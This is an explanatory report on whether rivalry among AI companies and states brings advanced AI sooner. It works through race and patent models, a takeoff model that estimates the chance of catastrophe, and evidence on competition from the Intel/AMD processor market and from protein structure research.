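# Does Competition Between AI Companies and Between States Bring Advanced AI Sooner?

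## How rivalry could bring advanced AI sooner

A handful of companies build the world's most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. They compete for customers, researchers and chips, and officials in Washington describe the contest as a race with China. Many people in the field believe that this rivalry brings advanced AI sooner than a less competitive industry would. Others think it mostly changes who does the work and how early the public sees the results. The answer matters to governments because a truce between rivals would slow AI development much more if rivalry sets the pace than if chips and ideas do.

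"Advanced AI" here means transformative AI, systems that change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A related concept is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define in *Against racing to AGI* as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The frontier is the most capable models at a given time, including unreleased ones, since companies use new models internally before they sell them. The capability timeline is when developers first build systems with given abilities, and the deployment timeline is when they release those systems or put them to use. A rival's launch can lead a company to release a model three months earlier without anyone building a more capable model sooner.

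### The claim and the reply

A developer has two reasons to hurry. The first is that the technology is valuable, which would be true even for a company with no rivals. The second is race pressure, the incentive that comes from a rival's expected progress, and only this one makes a month of extra care seem to help a competitor.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject racing, present its supporters' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Whatever the other side does, racing gives a higher payoff (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. People who hold the strong version of the claim add that the gains compound, since better AI helps build the next AI.

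The reply is the reallocation argument, which holds that rivalry brings products out earlier but hardly advances the frontier. At any moment the world has only so many AI chips and so many people who can train a frontier model. Rivals duplicate each other's research, hire each other's staff and use chips to serve customers so as not to lose market share. Progress might even be slower, since one developer with all the chips could run larger experiments than five developers with a fifth each. But the argument assumes that rivalry moves resources only between kinds of capability work. Competition over a fixed pool can still hasten AGI if it moves resources from safety work into speed, as formal models such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* show.

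Few people hold either view without qualification. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he also concedes, against his company's interest, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a race to AGI is under way. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes whether people are racing from whether their incentives really form a race. This distinction matters for whether anyone could persuade the racers to stop, but it hardly affects when advanced AI arrives, because a company that wrongly believes it is in a race spends just as much.

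### What progress is made of

Rivalry can speed up frontier AI development only by increasing its inputs (chips, algorithms, researchers and data) or by leading developers to use them better.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, as developers ran more and better chips for longer. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, better algorithms also cut the training compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. On these figures, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithms, grows about thirtyfold a year.

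Some of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly model recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their runs were tiny by frontier standards, so the ratio may not hold at larger scale.

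Adding only researchers or only chips brings diminishing returns. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling the chips for the same staff then makes software progress only about 37% faster (2 to the power 0.45 is 1.37). The model also implies that poaching researchers does little to speed up the industry unless the new employer has more chips per head, because the industry's total labour stays the same.

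AI progress depends on how a company divides its chips as well as on how many it owns. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative split in which capabilities research takes 64% of a developer's compute and customers take 19%. They estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that would follow once AI automates AI research, by about a year. This is a modelled guess about a deliberate policy, but it suggests that competition for customers would also slow AI progress if it moved chips out of research on that scale.

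### Three channels

Race pressure may shorten timelines by raising spending, by cutting testing and by punishing restraint.

The most visible way rivalry could bring advanced AI sooner is through spending. A company buys more chips because its rival has, as Google and Microsoft did after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Spending is also the most direct way, since the money buys the inputs needed to develop AI.

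Rivalry can also lead companies to cut safety testing, but this mostly brings forward the release of a model that already exists. The standard example is a company that halves its safety checks to launch before a rival. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covers the danger that racing developers will release unsafe and error-prone systems, but expert concern doesn't measure how much testing any developer has skipped. Skipping tests speeds up the development of more capable AI only when the tests would have delayed a new model's use in research, or when the testers and their chips go back to building models.

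Rivalry could also bring advanced AI sooner by discouraging companies and countries from slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This channel is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe the pause a company would have taken without this pressure.

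Competition acts separately on investment, research effort and the spread of improvements, which "need not move together" (*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026). Delaying a training run also need not delay capabilities by the same amount. When Anthropic put off a training run by six weeks, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continued in the meantime.

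### What would have happened anyway

If spending rises after a rival's launch, the launch may or may not be the cause. To judge, we have to guess what the same developers would have done without the rival. An argument about ChatGPT shows how much the conclusion depends on that guess.

Paul Christiano led early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used in ChatGPT that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano (2023) defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that it had sped up AI very little. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by setting off a contest between Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that this was not inevitable, because hardly any other lab had built the same training pipeline in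 the year and a half after GPT-3. Christiano thought it was nearly inevitable, because the public had underrated language models and the gap between their reputation and their abilities "was going to get closed sooner or later", probably when GPT-4 came out.

Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an extra 2–5%. Christiano guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money would have three to five times the effect of ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go directly toward AGI.

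The effect of an event that would have happened anyway is the gap between when it happened and when it would otherwise have happened, which may be a week or two years. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* criticises Christiano for treating "someone else would have done it" as "it made no difference", though in the thread Christiano agreed that doing things sooner matters. It is also a mistake to credit every launch, funding round and leadership decision with a huge effect, because the effects would then add up to far more than all the variation in investment there ever was. This objection still leaves room for many fairly large effects, because, as a commenter defending Habryka pointed out, the variances of independent events add up, not their effects. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each have moved it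 by $10 billion.

### From money to months

A short formula turns extra resources into time. Suppose that effective compute grows g-fold a year, and that rivalry gives a developer a one-time m-fold increase on top. On the trend alone the developer would have needed t years to get there, where g to the power t equals m. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

months gained = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

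With g = 4, a doubling (m = 2) saves 6 months. Four is a low, round number for g, and a doubling saves less time as g rises. The true value of g depends mostly on algorithmic progress, for which estimates differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares an older estimate of threefold a year with its own estimate of 16- to 60-fold, which measures how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match an existing capability.

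| Growth of effective compute per year | Where the figure comes from | Worth of a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | round number | 6.0 months |
| 5× | training compute only (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months |
| 15× | the same, with algorithms improving 3× | 3.1 months |
| 30× | the same, with algorithms improving 6× | 2.4 months |
| 80–300× | the same, with algorithms improving 16–60× (MIRI) | 1.9–1.5 months |

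So the months calculated with g = 4 are closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. The formula also takes m as a multiple of effective compute, and doubling a budget seldom doubles effective compute. Still, its results agree fairly well with Christiano's intuition. If a 2–5% rise in investment meant 2–5% more effective compute, advanced AI would arrive 5 to 13 days sooner. Habryka's multiplier would raise that to somewhere between two weeks and two months.

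A one-time doubling of effective compute is a level shift, which puts a developer six months ahead of a fourfold annual growth trend and keeps it six months ahead. A growth change makes the trend itself steeper. At fourfold annual growth, effective compute rises 1,024-fold in five years. At fivefold growth, the same increase takes 4.3 years, about 8 months less, and a target that was ten years away would be reached almost 17 months early. For any target more than about three and a half years away, a permanent move from fourfold to fivefold growth saves more time than a single doubling.

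Even if AI speeds up AI research, an early lead would not snowball. If the pace of research depends only on how capable current models are, a developer that reaches some level three months early will reach every later level exactly three months early. The lead would more likely shrink, because chip factories expand over time regardless of how capable the latest model is. Rivalry would have to keep adding inputs year after year to bring advanced AI sooner by a growing number of months.

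A developer may instead lose some of its gain later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a developer making an unusually large one-time increase in training compute, which "brings future capabilities into the present" but is a pace it cannot sustain. Suppose a company doubles its effective compute at once, then runs short of money or chips, so that its compute grows threefold a year instead of fourfold. The doubling puts it six months ahead of where it would have been without the rival, but that lead is gone after about two years and five months, and if the shortage lasts longer, the company falls behind.

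Shortages of that kind are plausible. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, half as fast as the compute used in frontier training. The leading labs can increase their compute faster than chip sales grow for now because they use only a minority of the world's AI compute. But they may take a much larger share within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and their growth would then depend on total chip production. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the scaling since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that the longest run that makes sense is about nine months and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. A chip shortage would also slow algorithmic progress if research depends on compute as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI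 Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

Christiano made the reverse argument in 2023, that holding spending down now will make it grow faster later from a lower base. In both cases, the developer moves back towards the path it would have taken anyway, but this takes years. If transformative AI arrives before the slowdown that follows extra early spending, it arrives sooner by the full number of months gained.

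## Race models: how much faster competing labs would go

Estimating how much extra effort a rival causes is harder than estimating how many months that effort saves. Economists have modelled the effect of rivalry on effort since the late 1970s, at first for companies racing for a patent and lately for labs racing to AGI. In most of the models, rivals move faster than the same companies would under one owner, but how much faster depends heavily on assumptions about the prize, the danger and the supply of research.

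### Patent races

In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Loury modeled several identical companies competing for one invention. The first to succeed wins a prize and the others get nothing. Each company decides once, at the start, how much to spend on research. That spending determines its success rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the invention if nobody has made it yet. A company that spends less can still win by luck. If the companies' chances are independent, the expected wait until one succeeds is one divided by the sum of their success rates. For example, two companies that each succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year have an expected wait of one year.

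Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, writes the expected profit of a company with success rate x as

x × V / (r + X) − c(x)

where V is the prize, r is the interest rate, X is the sum of all the companies' success rates and c(x) is the cost of buying the rate x. A company that raises x improves its own chance of winning and, by raising X, worsens everyone else's. Economists call gains at a rival's expense business stealing. Each company counts its own gain and ignores its rivals' loss, so together they do more research than would be best for them jointly. When another rival joins, each company spends less, because it is less likely to win. Total research still rises, and the invention comes sooner.

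Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption in Loury's model. Loury's companies pay for all their research up front, while Lee and Wilde's keep paying until one of them succeeds. A new rival then shortens the time each company expects to pay, so each spends faster. In Loury's model a new rival makes each company spend less, but in both models it brings the invention sooner.

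For a rough sense of size, take a prize of 1, interest of 5% a year and a cost of half the square of the success rate. The formulas then give these expected waits:

| Companies | Rivals paying up front | The same companies acting jointly, paying up front | Rivals paying as they go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 months | 27.8 months | 8.8 months |
| 3 | 8.6 months | 24.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 4 | 7.0 months | 21.7 months | 3.5 months |

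The exact months depend on arbitrary inputs, but the pattern is informative. Two rivals paying up front get the invention in less than half the time they would take if they shared the prize, but they spend more than five times as much. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) warn of such "excessively fast research" in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*. Adding companies shortens the wait even when they act jointly, because each newcomer brings its own laboratory. Some of the speed that people credit to competition therefore comes from extra capacity.

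AI companies don't fit either cost assumption neatly, because they commit to data centres up front but pay salaries and chip rental as they go. Vickers combined both kinds of cost in one model and could not establish whether each company would increase or reduce its effort as rivals joined.

Vickers also doubts that these are models of races at all, since "in races past efforts do matter". In these models, a company that has worked for five years without success is exactly where it was on the first day, so nobody can be ahead. When Vickers made companies complete several stages, they competed hardest when they were close together and near the finish, and a leader's rivals eased off. If AI works like this, race pressure depends more on the gap between the leading labs than on how many there are. A lab with a two-year lead would feel little pressure even in a crowded industry.

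### When more rivals change nothing

The reallocation argument also has a formal version. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, noticed that the earlier models allow each company only one research project. When they let each company run as many projects as it liked, the number of companies no longer affected the amount of R&D.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 to a company that makes it alone. If more than one company makes it, they undercut each other and earn nothing. Each project costs 10 and has a 20% chance of success. An extra project earns money only if every other project fails, whoever owns the others. The fourth project is therefore worth 100 × 0.8³ × 0.2, or 10.2, which just covers its cost, while a fifth would be worth only 8.2. So a monopolist runs four projects, two companies run two each, and four companies run one each.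 In every case, the chance that at least one project succeeds is 59%.

This result depends on the strong assumption that a second success destroys the profit from the first. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar models, and all earn revenue from them. If the second company to succeed makes some profit, partly by taking it from the first, then splitting the projects among more owners gives each owner a reason to run more of them.

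Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed this literature and concluded that theory offers no prediction about competition and innovation that holds across market conditions. The survey's most useful distinction is between innovators who have exclusive rights to their innovation and those who don't. With exclusive rights, competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate, partly because a monopolist's new product replaces its own old one. The monopolist gains only the difference in profit, while a newcomer gains all the profit from its product. Without exclusive rights, competition generally weakens the incentive, because each company expects a smaller share of the market for the new technology.

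Today's AI models look closer to the non-exclusive case, since rivals match a new capability fairly soon and no patent stops them. AGI might be different if the first lab to build it could stay ahead permanently. Much of the theoretical case that racing speeds up AI development therefore depends on companies believing, rightly or wrongly, that the first to build AGI will take most of the prize.

### Racing to the Precipice

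*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced what became the standard model of an AI race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first AI. If the winner chose safety 0.7, the AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it is happy for any team to succeed) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

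Suppose enmity is 1 and μ is 1, so that giving up all safety helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, two teams both choose safety 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the teams know their capabilities, the chance rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is just behind, has a specific reason to take risks.

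In the model, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than safety to winning, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ (the importance of capability relative to safety) at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five.

In the model, scores determine who builds AI first, but nothing connects a score to a date. If we read a higher score as an earlier arrival, cutting safety does bring AI sooner. How much sooner depends on how much time each unit of safety adds, which the model omits. The model supports the claim that rivalry leads developers to skimp on safety, but we can't use it to estimate whether the timeline shortens by a week or a decade.

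### Moving a fixed pool towards speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, includes arrival times in its model. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In the model, splitting the same pool of resources among more firms raises total speed.

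The reason is the business-stealing effect in the patent models. A firm without rivals that moves one chip from safety to speed only gets advanced AI sooner. A firm with nine rivals also takes some of their chance of winning, and most of the danger it adds falls on others. Each firm therefore puts a larger share of its chips into speed, even though the industry owns no more chips than before.

In the model, firms also expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size, but they race even when it is larger and they expect to lose. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size, it can also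 reduce the risk of doom because some of the resources go to safety, but above that size it increases the risk. A cap on chips would therefore slow the race in any market but might add danger in one with few firms.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that a larger possible disaster doesn't make competitors any more cautious about deploying AGI. In the model, two players each choose when to deploy, and a disaster harms both equally, whoever causes it. That harm lowers a player's payoff from going first and from waiting by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. The result depends on assuming that the other player will deploy anyway, so that waiting protects nobody, and it concerns only the timing of deployment.

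### Gan's model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the effect of rivalry in months. The model covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top experts in every field. Each lab always gives 5% of its chips to safety research. It chooses a fixed share for capabilities research and uses the rest to serve customers. Each lab's stock of chips doubles every six months, whatever the lab does.

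Quadrupling the chips in research only doubles its pace, though better models make research up to ten times as productive by the end of the period. With Gan's numbers, a lab that puts s percent of its chips into research finishes in T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/s)

With a 50% share, this gives 18 months. Halving the share to 25% gives 22 months rather than double the time, 36 months, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

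Gan measures the danger of going faster as hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe such as losing control of AI would occur. Safety researchers learn something every month that makes every later model less dangerous. A month's delay therefore lowers the hazard still to come, although it also adds a month of living with existing models. Gan calls the net reduction the value of a month, which is 8.3% when labs put half their chips into research. If all three labs took one month longer, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

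A lab would refuse that month because, if one of three level labs delays alone, its expected payoff falls by 2.75%. It loses 0.25% because money that comes later is worth less. The rest comes from a lower chance of winning the prize. Gan treats the prize as a contest in which each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a month's delay cuts the lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%, or by a twentieth. The prize is half of the lab's expected payoff, so this lowers the payoff by another 2.5%.

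Against this the lab counts only the danger that it removes from its own research, a third of the industry's. The month must therefore be worth 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, across the industry before one lab will accept it. Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle and divides it into three parts:

- 0.25% is discounting, which an industry acting as one would count too.
- 0.50% is the hazard externality, which exists because two thirds of the danger comes from the other labs.
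- 7.5% is the contest for the prize.

Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all the labs, nobody gains or loses ground. The hurdle is then only the 0.25%, a thirty-third of what it is in the race. These are the outcomes:

| Case | Chips in research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
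| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Rivalry among three labs thus shortens the takeoff period by 51 months. Removing the contest alone restores 37 of those months. If the hazard externality is removed first, the formula gives a takeoff period of about 37 months, and removing the contest then adds the remaining 32. In either order, the contest accounts for well over half of the lost time.

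The table has nearly every lab abandoning research under the common rule, which no company or government is proposing. Gan also finds the best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year. It puts 7.7% of chips into research and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47%. (One lab slowing down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule does, and an accord that covers safety audits but not speed leaves the labs' reasons to hurry in place.)

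Almost none of the speedup in this model comes from cutting safety work. Moving all of the 5% of chips used for safety into research would shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to 17.5. Research can gain far more from the 45% of chips that serve customers. Safety work in a real company also includes testing that delays an AI system for weeks, which a model of chip shares cannot represent.

### More labs, or no secrets

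In Gan's table, a third lab brings the end of the takeoff period forward by almost ten months and a fourth by another three. A fifth has no effect, because every lab has already moved all it can into research. This pattern depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard stays the same as labs are added, so that each new lab leaves every lab responsible for a smaller share of it. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the racing hurdle is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% again with five. The race is then fastest with three labs, and adding a fifth makes every lab a little more patient, although total hazard still rises.

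More surprisingly, full publication slows the labs to the pace of the common rule, 69 months. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all the labs work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances everyone's frontier, so each lab faces all the danger its work creates.

Gan largely assumes away the speedup many people expect from openness, which lets every lab build on the others' discoveries. In the model, the shared frontier advances at a rate that depends on the average lab's effort, so three labs pooling their findings go no faster than one. The incentive to slow down is a real insight, but it depends on labs publishing everything immediately. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and a lab that holds some work back has a private reason to hurry again. The model also leaves out the spread of findings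 to foreign labs.

### How much the months depend on the inputs

The 18 months is an input to Gan's model. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as do the three labs and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan then assumes that racing labs put 50% of their chips into research and sets the size of the contest to produce that share. Labs at that share forgo 8.3% a month. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75% a month, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5% to the contest. The 7.5% is therefore the size the contest would need to be to produce the assumed share, and nobody has measured a contest of that size.

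Factors other than the contest could explain the gap. Gan discounts the future at 3% a year. At about 33% a year, a rate that a backer of risky start-ups might well demand, discounting and the hazard externality would account for the full 8.3% without the contest. A common rule would still lengthen such labs' takeoff period to about 37 months, so rivalry would shorten it by 19 months rather than 51.

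The labs' view of the danger matters even more. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The labs then forgo only 1.7% a month, the common rule gives about 48 months by the formula above, and rivalry saves 30 months instead of 51. If labs think the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, they would put more than half their chips into research even if speed didn't improve their chance of winning the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, though for a broader question than a takeoff at full speed. If lab leaders hold similar views, they are hurrying mainly because they see little to gain from waiting, and reducing competition between them would do little to slow them down.

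The model also breaks down when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes 50% the labs' best choice. If Gan keeps the contest as strong as before, labs facing a 9-month takeoff period go to the 95% limit and finish in 7 months. With a 36-month period, they slow down slightly and finish in 39 months. Over this range, the contest changes the date by only a few months from Gan's starting assumption. The large numbers appear only in comparison with a common rule, under which labs almost stop.

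Labs in this model also cannot react to their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed as they observe each other's progress, which becomes visible only after a deployment lag. According to Gan's summary, low risk sustains a perpetual race and high risk rules it out, while hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. This contradicts Tan's claim that danger deters nobody. The two models differ in whether a firm that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too.

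### Where the resources come from

These models make very different assumptions about the supply of research. In the patent models, a company can always buy more research, and its rivals' purchases don't raise the price. This assumption almost guarantees that more rivals mean more research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the supply stays fixed when more firms share it, so rivalry can only change how they use it. Gan gives each lab a stock of chips that doubles every six months, so adding a lab adds a full stock of chips, but rivalry doesn't make any lab's stock grow faster.

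AI chips probably fall in between, since a company can outbid its rivals this year and factories can expand in response over several years. In Gan's model, with the research share still at 50%, the takeoff period would last about 21 months instead of 18 if each lab's chips grew 2.5-fold a year, as total chip sales do, instead of fourfold. If rivalry keeps growth at the higher rate, it also shortens takeoff by those three months, which Gan's comparison with a common rule leaves out.

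Gan's model also covers only the takeoff period, the last stretch of development, which begins when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. It therefore excludes any effect rivalry may have had on how soon AI reaches that point. ChatGPT's effect on spending, the response to DeepSeek and the contest with China all bear on whether the industry's resources grew faster, and the models offer hardly any guidance on that.

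## Competition and innovation speed in processors, protein science and telephones

Race models differ on how much a rival speeds up research, and few of their inputs come from data. In older industries, economists have used data on prices, sales and the pace of improvement to estimate how fast innovation would have gone with more or less competition.

Joseph Schumpeter started the debate in 1942 by arguing that concentrated industries innovate more. Economists who follow him reason that competition removes the profit that rewards an invention. Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962, because a monopolist's new product replaces its own old one. Economists call this the replacement effect. If the old product earns 100 a year and a better one would earn 150, innovating is worth only 50 a year to the monopolist but up to 150 to a newcomer.

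### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the two arguments. In its model, each industry has two companies, which are either level or one step apart. Fierce competition leaves level companies with little profit, so they gain a lot by pulling ahead, which is called the escape-competition effect. A company that is behind can only catch up to a level position, where fiercer competition would reduce its profit, so competition discourages it from innovating.

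The overall effect of competition depends on how often companies are level with their rivals. When competition is weak, level companies have little reason to try to get ahead, so most industries stay level and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is strong, one company soon pulls ahead and the laggard sees little point in catching up, so more competition slows innovation. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U.

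Aghion and colleagues found this shape in British data from 1973 to 1994, covering 311 companies in 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Their fitted curve peaks at a margin of about 5% of sales, with over a third fewer weighted patents at a 10% margin and 44% fewer at no margin. Because innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, they repeated the estimate using policy changes that altered competition, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations, and got almost the same curve. When they measured innovation by research spending instead, in a much smaller sample, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant.

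In the model, competition speeds up an industry more when laggards can easily copy the leader, because copying keeps companies level. If a leader keeps half its revenue as profit, the formulas give these changes in the pace of the industry's best technology:

| Average time for a laggard to catch up by copying alone | Effect of moving from full collusion to full competition |
|---|---|
| Never | 9% slower |
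| 3.3 years | 1% faster, with a peak of 2% in between |
| 2 years | 12% faster |
| 1 year | 42% faster |

The inputs are arbitrary, but the direction matters for AI, where rivals copy each other quickly.

### Intel without AMD

Intel and AMD together sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated how fast processors would have improved if AMD had never existed. They used quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on prices, costs, market shares, research spending and processor speed, which doubled about every seven quarters.

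Nobody has observed Intel without AMD, so Goettler and Gordon built a model of the industry. Each quarter, buyers decide whether to upgrade or wait, and the companies set prices and research budgets taking those decisions into account. A company either improves its best chip by 20% in a quarter or doesn't, and more research makes improvement more likely. A company that is behind improves more easily because it can learn from the leader. Goettler and Gordon chose the model's parameters so that simulated prices, market shares and innovation rates came close to the real ones. Then they removed AMD and ran the simulation again.

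| Industry | Chance of a 20% advance in the best chip each quarter | Average price | Research spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | $194 | $0.83 billion |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | $297 | $1.67 billion |
| Intel and an equally strong copy of itself | 50.1% | $147 | $0.65 billion |

Without a competitor, Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster. Over the 12 years of data, it would have reached the same performance about six months earlier. It would have spent twice as much on research to do so, and higher prices would have left its customers worse off by $12 billion a year.

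The main reason is that processors don't wear out. Someone who owns one will buy another only if it is much better, and 82% of PC purchases in 2004 were replacements. Even without AMD, Intel would have had to compete with every chip it had already sold. The replacement effect is weak here because a chip that someone bought three years ago no longer earns Intel anything. A monopolist can also charge more for each upgrade, so it gains more from making a better chip.

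The result reverses under other conditions. If many people are buying their first computer, a monopolist can sell chips without improving them, so two rivals innovate faster. Rivals are also faster when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. The result depends too on spillovers, meaning how easily a laggard learns from the leader. If it learns nothing, it eventually gives up and the leader innovates less. If it learns as easily as AMD and Intel did from each other under their patent-sharing agreements, getting ahead is worth little. With spillovers at 40% of that level, two equal companies innovate 11% faster than a monopolist.

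The number of companies never changed during the period, so the 4.2% estimate depends on how well the model describes buyers and research costs. A formal statistical test rejects the model, but Goettler and Gordon consider such rejections typical for models of this kind.

Goettler and Gordon's work also challenges the inverted U between competition and innovation. Aghion and colleagues assume that a laggard automatically copies the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances, so a leader gains nothing from innovating and never does. Goettler and Gordon's model lets leaders keep innovating. In a version with nondurable goods, leaders innovate faster as competition rises and the inverted U disappears. With durable goods, more competition between similar products makes laggards innovate more as well, at least until they fall so far behind that they give up.

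### Racing to publish protein structures

Biologists usually work out a protein's structure by growing a crystal of it, recording how the crystal scatters X-rays and fitting a three-dimensional model to the data. They deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records dates and standard measures of quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 20,434 structures from this archive, each the first for its protein, to measure how competition affects scientific work.

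They predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract from facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other to solve a protein near the top of this ranking than one near the bottom. They also finished the top-ranked proteins about two and a half months faster and did noticeably worse work on them.

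Important proteins might be harder to solve well, although controlling for a protein's size made little difference. To separate difficulty from competition, Hill and Stein compared ordinary labs with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first and publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs. They took slightly longer on important proteins. Using these groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein found that competition shortened other labs' work on important proteins by just over four months, or 20%, and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

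Yet the groups outside the race deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average. One reason is that they seldom wrote a paper first, while other labs usually waited until they had a draft. Their proteins were also somewhat smaller and simpler. Scientists who want credit work faster when they have rivals, but those who don't need the credit can release the same kind of result much earlier.

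Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists how long they would take to finish a project with promising early results. Those told to assume that a rival was very unlikely said 17 months on average, and those told to assume that one was very likely said 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six. The time saved was much larger than the reported loss of care, though people may be reluctant to admit to being less careful. Hill and Stein ran the same experiment across ten fields, including structural biology, with 8,237 researchers in total. In every field, those facing a likely rival planned to finish sooner.

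These scientists were hurrying to avoid a fairly modest loss. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the losing team in a race is only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winner gets more attention.

The four months cover only the last stage of a project, since the measurement starts once a team has collected its X-ray data. They show that competition leads teams to release results sooner once they have the data, but not whether it leads them to start projects sooner.

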